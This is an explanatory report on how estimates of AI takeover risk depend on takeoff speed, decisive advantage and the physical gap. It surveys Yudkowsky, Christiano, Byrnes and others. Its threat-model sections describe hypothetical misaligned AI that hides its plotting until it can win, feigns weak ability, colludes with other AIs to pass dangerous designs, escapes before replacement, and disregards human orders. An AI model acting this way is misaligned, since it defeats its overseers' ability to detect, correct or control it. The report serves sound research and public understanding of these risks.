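# How estimates of AI takeover risk depend on takeoff speed, decisive advantage and the gap between thinking and building

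## What the three assumptions are and how they enter an estimate

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. None has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability of one by counting past cases. A takeover estimate is a probability that comes from a person's judgment or a model, and it means little without its date range and conditions. Estimates run from well under 1 percent to near certainty. Much of the disagreement is about three assumptions: how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, how hard it is for one actor to gain the ability to overpower all the others, and how large the gap is between human-level thinking and building dangerous technology.

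### What the published figures measure

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes. In the next survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and appeared in September 2026, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The report adds that only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied.

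Other well-known estimates are also near 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked a panel of experts about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 10 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2 percent if it is slow.

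These numbers are similar mostly by coincidence. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years and counts only extinction. The panel's covers most of a century, counts deaths, and is conditional on a stated scenario. The AI Impacts question has no end date and includes disempowerment that leaves everyone alive. None is strictly a takeover estimate, though the AI Impacts question comes closest. The panel's figure, for example, excludes a takeover without mass death but includes a deadly AI accident in which no AI system gained power.

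### Takeoff, and why "slow" can be quick

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known division of it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His clock starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops when a machine is radically superintelligent. In her reading notes on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, the researcher Katja Grace gives his three ranges: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks seems to have no home in this scheme.)

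Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure takeoff differently, from near human-level AI to the point when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. An eight-month takeoff is therefore fast by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

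The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output instead of the machine's ability. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which means it grows roughly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Output could therefore double over four years and again in the fifth, and the takeoff would still count as slow, although the same fourfold growth would take half a century at today's pace. The definition requires an intermediate stage of growth but doesn't require it to last long. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one, but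 he still expects it to end in runaway growth.

According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, who built a mathematical model of takeoff, thinks "slow" is the wrong name for this kind of path. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within a year.

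| | Start | End | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades to centuries |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near human-level AI | AI far beyond people in almost all areas, or doing almost all productive work | Days to months | Years or decades |
| Christiano | None; compares doublings of world output | None | No complete four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | A complete four-year doubling first |
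| Davidson | AI can do 20% of jobs by value | AI can do 100% | No cut-off; predicts about three years | No cut-off |

Authors use "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" very differently. In this report, a fast takeoff is one too short for institutions to react, which means anything from days to about a year depending on the author. A slow takeoff is one whose intermediate stages are visible and in wide use, even if they all pass within a few years.

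### Growth in capability and growth in the economy

Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can classify the same history in opposite ways, because Bostrom's tracks what AI can do and Christiano's tracks how AI changes the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate disagreements. Language models drafted most of this text from the research organisation RAND, and people checked and revised it. It uses "takeoff" for the speed at which capabilities improve and "diffusion" for the speed at which existing capabilities change the economy. For example, a laboratory might use each new system to build the next one and sell none of them for a while. Capabilities would then improve quickly while outsiders saw very little.

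*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two further reasons, both from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, why output may be a poor gauge. Regulators can delay a product such as a self-driving car for years after it works, but a dangerous system can do harm without their approval. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its ability. If it needed another year of improvement before it could win a conflict, its best plan would be to look mediocre until then.

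Even without delay or deceit, growth in total output can be misleading. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In an invented example, the AI part starts at a thousandth of output and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Although the AI part's growth rate never changes, total output grows by about 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third, and multiplies more than fivefold in the fourth.

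Both kinds of growth affect takeover risk. Capability limits what a misaligned system could do, while diffusion affects how much warning people get and how many capable AI systems other people already have when trouble starts.

### Decisive advantage and the physical gap

A decisive advantage, which Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", is "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. Barrett and Baum (2016) adopt his definition in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Great wealth does not meet this standard, and neither does the ability to do terrible damage, since an AI that wrecked civilisation and perished with it would not have dominated the world. The holder of a decisive advantage might also never use it, so Barrett and Baum treat gaining the advantage and causing a catastrophe with it as two separate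 steps.

A lead is the number of months by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival, and it is much weaker than a decisive advantage. How much a lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If the lead is six months and takeoff lasts a week, the front-runner finishes before its rival begins. With the same lead and a ten-year takeoff, the rival is only six months behind throughout, which may not be enough for the front-runner to subdue anyone.

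The physical gap is the time, experiments, materials and machines needed to get from human-level thinking to working dangerous technology. Yudkowsky once imagined minds that run a million times faster than ours and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. A bacterial culture in their laboratory would still grow at the usual rate. Suppose that a weapon takes two years to develop, with eighteen months spent thinking and six spent growing, machining and testing things. Even infinitely fast thought would only shorten the project to six months, unless the thinker were also good enough to need fewer tests. People who call the physical gap small usually believe that an AI would be good enough to need fewer.

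### The chain

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Plenty of software does things nobody intended without threatening anyone's control of the world. For misalignment to end in a takeover by seizure of power, four things have to hold:

- *A*: a misaligned AI tries to gain power within the period in question.
- *U*: nobody corrects it in time, whether by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off.
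- *D*: a decisive advantage is attainable, in that the technology and resources the AI could plausibly command would be enough against everyone else, including states and other AI systems.
- *B*: the physical means are within reach, so that the AI can get what it needs built before others stop it or catch up.

The probability of the whole chain is a product:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(A)\times P(U \mid A)\times P(D \mid A,U)\times P(B \mid A,U,D)$$

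The vertical bar means "given that". This condition matters because an AI that has already escaped correction is probably capable, and so more likely than an average system to succeed at the later steps. Multiplying four probabilities judged in isolation therefore tends to underestimate the risk.

Takeoff speed mainly affects *U*. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Takeoff speed also affects *D*, since it determines how much a lead is worth, and it may affect *A*, since researchers with more time may get better at giving AI the goals they want. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, but is not unambiguously safer. A slower takeoff may lower the hazard, which is the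 chance that catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened yet, but it may also add many months of exposure to that hazard.

The difficulty of gaining a decisive advantage affects *D*. The physical gap affects both *B* and *U*, since a long building period gives people more chances to notice. None of the three assumptions determines whether developers can give AI the goals they intend, which makes up most of *A*, so two people could agree on all three and still reach very different estimates.

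The chain also leaves out slow loss of control, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions, with no single seizure of power. This route doesn't require a decisive advantage, so anyone who thinks it could happen has to add its probability to the product.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much a result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed. The estimate is the product of the four factors, *a*, *u*, *d* and *b*, so halving any one of them halves the estimate. All four matter equally in proportional terms, and one deserves more attention than the others only if informed people's estimates of it span a wider range.

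In percentage points, however, a change in *d* changes the estimate by that amount times *aub*. Even a strong argument about the physical gap will therefore barely change the estimate of someone who puts *a* close to zero. If someone thinks *a*, *u* and *d* are all nearly certain, their estimate is close to *b*.

The expert panel's forecasts rise fivefold, from 2 percent under slow progress to 10 percent under rapid progress, but this difference doesn't isolate the effect of any one assumption in the chain. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both physical and cognitive tasks. Moving from one to the other changes how capable AI is by 2030 and probably shrinks the physical gap too. Any test of takeoff speed alone has the same problem, because if a faster takeoff raises both *u* and *d*, a calculation that changes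 only *u* will understate the effect of speed.

### How the assumptions came together and came apart

The starting point is an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and each generation of machines could then build a better one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that Good added the condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable.

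Yudkowsky turned this into a claim about who ends up with the power, and so presented speed and concentration of power as one idea. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected the passage to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting, and he pictured a single project outpacing the rest of the world.

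Bostrom gave the idea its most careful form. He wrote the growth of a machine's intelligence as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. From a point he called crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so each gain speeds up the next. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* reads him as expecting a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage mainly because takeoff would be so fast, taking a few days or hours, that no existing institution or technology could get in the way.

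The diagram that Barrett and Baum drew from this literature shows how closely it had linked the assumptions. The diagram lists six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe: superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the first such AI, containment fails, humans fail to make its goals safe, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. In the diagram, the AI gains a decisive advantage if containment fails. None of the six conditions concerns factories, materials or experiments. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain.

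By then, critics had begun to treat the assumptions separately. Grace doubted that effort on a human-level system would either produce explosive growth by itself or soon bring the system to crossover. To show how far off crossover can be, she imagined Google making its own search 10 percent faster. If staff spend half a percent of their working time searching, the company saves only 0.05 percent of its time, which does very little to speed up the next improvement. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom she cites, objected that faster thought would soon be held up by slower processes, which makes the gap between thinking and building a separate question from takeoff speed. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. On that view, an intelligence explosion can happen without one project getting far ahead of the others, and a person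 can expect a slow takeoff with many competing AI systems and still hold a high takeover estimate.

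## The view that AI takeover is close to certain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if anyone builds a machine far more capable than people, using anything like today's methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, and the two made this claim the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky gives the reasons in more detail in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list, and he defended many of them in online conversations with other researchers in 2021. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with something like the breadth of human ability.)

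The claim applies only if somebody builds such a machine, and it has no end date. Yudkowsky has also been reluctant to give it a probability. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how likely it was that unforeseen luck would save humanity. Yudkowsky said he probably wouldn't publish such a figure if he had one, and when pressed would say only that it was below 10 percent. He said the chance was low largely because people were so badly prepared to use any luck that came. The following April he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* says that MIRI honestly believes its position and also thinks that stating it plainly is the best way to win over the public.

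Yudkowsky thinks safe superintelligence is possible. He writes that people could probably build it in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His standard of safety is low, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks existing methods won't meet even that standard in the time available.

### How the argument runs

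The argument starts from the claim that ability in one field carries over to others. Evolution selected human ancestors for skills such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same kind of brain later designed nuclear plants. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly simple core of reasoning works in almost any field, so a training process that finds this core produces many abilities at once. *The Basic Reasons I Expect AGI Ruin*, a shorter statement of the case, concludes that AI able to do science and engineering will probably far outperform people, either immediately or very quickly. Yudkowsky also sees no reason for progress to pause at human level. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

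Good aims don't spread in the same way. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goal may behave well in every situation its trainers try, so nothing corrects the goal. Yudkowsky's main evidence is again human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who invented contraception. This break also came late, since modern humans took up farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise and invented contraception long after that. He expects that when AI ability rises sharply, many safeguards will likewise fail at about the same time. This is a lot to rest on one case, and training a neural network differs from evolution in many respects. Yudkowsky answers that human evolution is the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence.

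The second step is the one-try argument. Developers can test weak systems repeatedly, but if a system that can kill everyone turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try" and thinks most of the danger comes from it. Developers have to do their safety training on weaker systems and hope it still works in a stronger one, under conditions they couldn't test. Some problems may not appear until a system is that capable. If deception appears about as early as the typical problem, about half of the problems would first appear in systems that can already deceive their developers.

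He thinks waiting helps only briefly, because two years after one group can destroy the world, five others will be able to. The front-runner would have to use its lead to stop all of them, which he calls a pivotal act. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is to burn all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. An AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't do this, so the developers would need one powerful enough that they have to get it right the first time.

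In Yudkowsky's usual story of how an AI could gain physical means, it emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the products in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines that run on sunlight and air. These spread around the world, get into people's blood and kill everyone at once. He offers the story as a lower bound, because if a person can think of one route, a much more capable mind should have at least that one and probably others that nobody has foreseen. He compares this to showing the plans of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from them why the air would come out cold. But the lower bound holds only if the route would work, and it's far from settled that such machines are feasible.

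The last step is concealment. In 2021 Yudkowsky described an AI that realizes it would gain by taking over and at first plots openly. Once it understands how its operators react, it hides the plotting, and they decide that their latest fix has worked. The AI then waits, showing no outward sign of its plans, while its chance of winning rises from, say, 90 percent to 99.9999 percent. It acts when further delay would gain it almost nothing.

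This is also his answer to the idea that gradual progress must give gradual warnings. An AI that can conceal 95 percent of a plot has good reason not to start, while one that is sure of concealing all of it can go ahead. Its behaviour can therefore change suddenly even if its skill at concealment improves gradually. He did allow that an AI might try to escape too early, perhaps because it expected its developers to replace it, and that the developers might catch it. But he doubted that governments would respond well, given how little Covid-19 had changed their institutions.

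### Which assumptions each step needs

| Step | Fast takeoff | Easy decisive advantage | Small physical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability spreads further than good aims | Helpful, since many safeguards then fail together | Not needed | Not needed |
| There is no second try | Not needed for failure to be final; helpful for the claim that earlier lessons won't be enough | Needed, since failure is final only if the AI can win | Needed, unless the AI can stay hidden while it builds |
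| The AI finds unforeseen physical means | Not needed | This step is meant to supply it | Needed |
| The AI hides until it can win | Not needed, though a slow takeoff gives people longer to find out | Needed, or there is nothing to wait for | Not needed |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of this argument holds without runaway self-improvement. Their book describes an AI called Sable that can't improve itself much until it has already taken over. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, writes in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that they chose this deliberately, to show that the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In 2021, Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as how a sufficiently capable AI would advance much further, not as how AI would reach human level. Larger training runs had meanwhile produced big gains without it.

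However, the takeoff in the story is still fast without self-improvement. Sable becomes dangerous because its developers find new ways to scale it up, and it takes over within months. The story shows that a system could take over before any runaway self-improvement, but it is much less informative about a world in which people spend ten years living with systems almost as capable as Sable.

The argument also doesn't depend on a single AI winning. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting for the day when an attack would succeed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. An AI assigned to check another's designs could approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. The AI systems would still need a decisive advantage,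 but they could hold it jointly. Their bargain would depend on being able to verify each other's promises, which Yudkowsky expects only of minds above human level.

The argument also doesn't need nanotechnology. Harms points out that the takeover in the book doesn't involve it, since Sable uses drugs and viruses that it develops. But these also need laboratory work, so removing nanotechnology changes the argument less than it seems to. If that work takes years, the AI has to stay hidden for years, and the argument then depends on concealment instead of fast construction.

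### Byrnes and the "brain in a box"

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, also expects a fast takeoff, but for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for a very fast takeoff, he predicts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. As evidence that such an AI is possible, he cites the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, simple enough for its design to fit in the genome.

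Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He measures takeoff from when the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant to AGI to when AI works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks this will take two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run producing nearly all of that progress. Once the new approach shows impressive results, he thinks the remaining research might take between 0 and 30 person-years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, in which, by his estimate, the same stage of research takes millions of person-years.

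In terms of Bostrom's ratio, many people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI will get steadily harder to improve but that the effort going into it will grow even faster. Byrnes instead thinks AI will be easy to improve. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so they pick up human skills quickly and then run short of things to imitate. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. It would need a lot of work to reach human level but little more to get past it. Self-improvement might shorten the last part of the takeoff, but by then it would hardly affect the outcome.

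If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and rules for giant data centres wouldn't apply to most of them. The developers might not even get round to releasing an early version. A leading group that kept its methods secret could use its lead for testing, but he thinks this would realistically give it only months.

Byrnes also thinks a decisive advantage would be hard to avoid. Christiano has suggested that safe AI systems could use up the opportunities a hostile one would need, such as poorly secured chips. Byrnes replies that a much better AI may still find many opportunities where a mediocre one would find none. Breaking the takeoff into three or five stages doesn't change his mind, because he expects at least one stage to be big enough to overwhelm everything before it. On the gap between thinking and building, he expects the world to already have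 enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, which could kill humanity and rebuild industry after very little preparation. In a version with a larger gap, AI first manoeuvres its way into power, and extinction follows only after the world has spent a few decades building chips and robots.

The description of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) gives Byrnes's "P(Doom)" as 90 percent but doesn't define doom or give a date. Much of the case for a fast takeoff rests on the premises that language models won't reach AGI and that their successor will be cheap to train. Byrnes's essay states both premises without defending them at length.

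Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several doubts when discussing *Foom and Doom 1*. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these designs might all share a limit because they share an approach. A third said that if language models stall, the main reason to expect dangerous AI soon disappears, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for a long time. Someone replied with an estimate that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years, which would let far more people experiment. The same reader thought that this and similar reasons couldn't by themselves justify more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within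 ten years. Byrnes himself guesses 5 to 25 years.

### Whether the 2025 book needs a sudden jump

In her review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objects that the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. They say that humanity gets only one try. Collier thinks this follows only if today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even if it's fairly fast, she expects people to get more than one try. She adds that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her, in response to an earlier version of the review, that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

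Harms makes the same defence at greater length. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth that astronomers have spotted late. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, all of it useful, but they get only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Likewise, an AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but it gives them no practice with one that can succeed. He agrees that a long, slow period of working with weaker systems would help, but he doesn't count it as another attempt.

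In the discussion below Harms's essay, Collier withdrew the claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, but maintained that the story needs a radical break between Sable and earlier systems, because Sable comes up with a workable plan to escape and take over in one night of thinking. Another commenter answered that earlier versions probably had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to carry them out, and that the technical advances in the story are about as big as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Collier asked why, in that case, lessons from the earlier systems' failures wouldn't help people against Sable.

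Her question separates two claims that the phrase "one shot" combines. The first is that a successful takeover is final, which is true at any takeoff speed. The second is that nothing people learn beforehand will be enough to prevent one, and a sudden jump in capability would be a strong reason to believe this. Without the jump, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on concealment and the difficulty of the problem. Both can support a high estimate of takeover risk, but it's harder to see how they make failure nearly certain.

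An estimate near certainty requires very high probabilities for the four factors in the chain. If each is 95 percent, the product is only 81 percent, and for the product to reach 95 percent the factors have to average nearly 99. Yudkowsky and Soares can defend numbers this high because they treat the factors as linked. If a misaligned mind is far enough above human level, its intelligence will probably let it avoid correction, gain a decisive advantage and find the physical means. Collier replies that no particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success also depends on what people and their own AI systems do to stop it. The biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do the bioengineering in takeover scenarios without many rounds of slow experiments.

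Some of the book's defenders defend a weaker claim than near-certainty. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that nobody can be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence will go well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance of ruin. Harms says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Collier said she would have agreed with a book that claimed there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying.

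## The view that slower change leaves the risk high

Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, accepts much of Yudkowsky's case but rejects the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He expects AI to transform the world before any system can overpower it, yet he still puts the chance of a takeover at about one in five. Other researchers describe how people could lose control even if no AI tries to seize it.

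### Christiano's argument about takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds AGI itself, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. The worse version would already bring almost as much economic growth and military power. For example, Christiano expects AI to make the world economy grow by perhaps 50 percent a year, which would double output in about twenty months, before it produces growth of 100 percent a year. He thinks the two will probably be years apart. Whoever builds the strongest system will then face rivals who have AI nearly as good and have had time to put it to use.

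On this view, AI has a large effect on the world earlier than it would in a fast takeoff, because weaker systems matter too. Christiano isn't certain of this and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The argument holds only if someone finds the worse version worth using. If that version looks unimpressive, as Byrnes expects of early brain-like AI, or if its developers keep it to themselves, society may get little practice with it before the better version arrives.

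### Before the exotic weapon

Christiano applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's takeover stories in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*. He grants that if somebody were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, the AI would win suddenly through nanotechnology. But real developers will have built many weaker systems before they build one that powerful. Those systems, he writes, will either "kill humans in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

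Suppose that developing nanotechnology requires an AI far above human level, while an AI somewhat above human level could take over using robots, ordinary weapons and control of computer networks. If the weaker AI is misaligned and nobody corrects it, it takes over before anyone has nanotechnology. If it works for people instead, they can use it to study alignment, improve their defences and demonstrate the danger to governments. Either way, an AI with nanotechnology never confronts a world much like today's. This rules out Yudkowsky's favourite example but leaves a good deal of the risk, because the weaker AI could still take over without nanotechnology.

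The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario could avoid this sequence by hiding its abilities. Christiano doubts that it could do so for long, because developers keep training systems to do impressive things, and training would select against a system that held back. He therefore expects an AI able to develop nanotechnology to follow others that had visibly done something slightly less impressive. This argument is stronger against hidden abilities than against hidden aims, because a system can do its best on every task while waiting for a chance to take over. Christiano agrees that very different motives could produce the same good behaviour in training.

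Like Collier three years later, he accepts that there is only one critical try, but he thinks people can learn useful things before it. For instance, researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, including cases in which an AI deceives its trainers. He thinks evolution is a weak guide to how training will turn out, since people can shape training deliberately, and he suggests animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks humans carefully bred for friendliness would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, though the method might fail far beyond it.

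Despite all this, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky on several points that keep his estimate high:

- The world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognizable within years, and there is a real chance that it takes only months.
- A catastrophe may well look like an abrupt coup. Letting AI control military robots might speed it up, but he thinks less than a year separates a world where AI only does research from one where it controls everything.
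- Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.
- Governments may respond badly even if they agree about the danger. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge, and Covid-19 lowered his confidence.

He also sees very little chance that people would keep meaningful control if incredibly powerful misaligned AI were already running on a server farm. He and Yudkowsky seem fairly close on *D* and *B* once AI is strong enough. They differ more over *A* and *U*, because Christiano thinks nobody yet knows how hard alignment is and expects weaker AI to help with it.

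### His probabilities

In April 2023 Christiano gave some figures on a podcast. Fortune (2023) quoted him as putting "maybe" a 10 to 20 percent chance on a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead, and as saying that the overall chance of doom shortly after human-level AI might be closer to 50-50. People confused the two, so he published a longer list. *Powerful AI* in this list means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" means more than half. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his breakdown:

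| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover happens later |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of an AI takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% for takeover, the 9% for other deaths, and a remaining 15% for other ways of going wrong |

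The rows overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. Only the 22 percent is a takeover estimate. It has no calendar date, but Christiano said almost all of it falls within ten years of powerful AI. Comparing the 11 percent with the 22 percent suggests that in roughly half of these takeovers, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. More than half of the 46 percent comes from outcomes in which AI never takes over.

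His estimates already assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would raise the 15 percent to about 50. He describes all the numbers as best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and says he might answer 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next. His 22 percent is therefore barely distinguishable from somebody else's 30, though he does disagree with people who think a takeover is nearly certain.

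In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano went through several factors that make things worse and said that one could remove almost any of them and still "be left with some risk". This is a different kind of argument from Yudkowsky's. It makes a moderate estimate of takeover risk hard to lower to zero, but it doesn't raise the estimate to one.

### Two ways of losing control

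In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that the usual image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong. He described two alternatives, which he called "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is best at problems whose results can be measured. In this scenario, as institutions rely on it more, companies raise their profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces reduce complaints partly by suppressing them. Investors still nominally own their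 shares, but when they try to use the profits to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

For a while people notice these problems and fix them. Eventually the system gets too complicated for them, so they leave fixing it to AI, which again pursues something easy to measure. Meanwhile people may be getting richer, and educated observers can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, so there may never be a day when everyone sees that people have lost control.

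The bang involves AI systems that want influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training to gain influence, and it would learn to pass tests for good behaviour. It would make itself useful until the world depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack would then cause a few systems to misbehave, the disruption would spread to others, and people would be unable to remove the systems that were left. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

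Christiano's "bang" scenario still fits the four-part chain, although many systems may share the decisive advantage and people have already built the physical means for them. His "whimper" scenario mostly doesn't fit, because no system in it has to overpower anyone. Christiano says that fast progress makes both problems worse, and that in a fast enough takeoff they would happen inside one laboratory instead of across the world, but he is still "scared even if we have several years."

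### When institutions stop needing people

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, makes the fullest case that people could lose control without a sudden takeover. A conference version appeared as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The paper argues that this could happen even if AI only improves step by step and no AI systems coordinate to seize power. The cause would be competition from machines in almost every role that people now fill, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

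Institutions serve people partly because laws and elections require them to, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers who will carry out its orders, so it can't ignore all of them for long. Even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep the population healthy and educated if the country's wealth comes from people's work.

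AI would weaken these reasons one at a time. When machines do the work more cheaply, firms stop paying wages, strikes lose their force, and the state gets its revenue from AI companies instead of workers. When software runs the offices and machines guard the streets, a government no longer needs thousands of people to obey its orders. Elections may continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them, and voters also get their information from AI. The laws may stay the same, but people have less and less power to enforce them.

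Culture loses a similar safeguard. In the past, a way of life that left people unable to work or raise children tended to die out with its followers. If machines keep the economy going, ideas that are bad for people can spread without this check.

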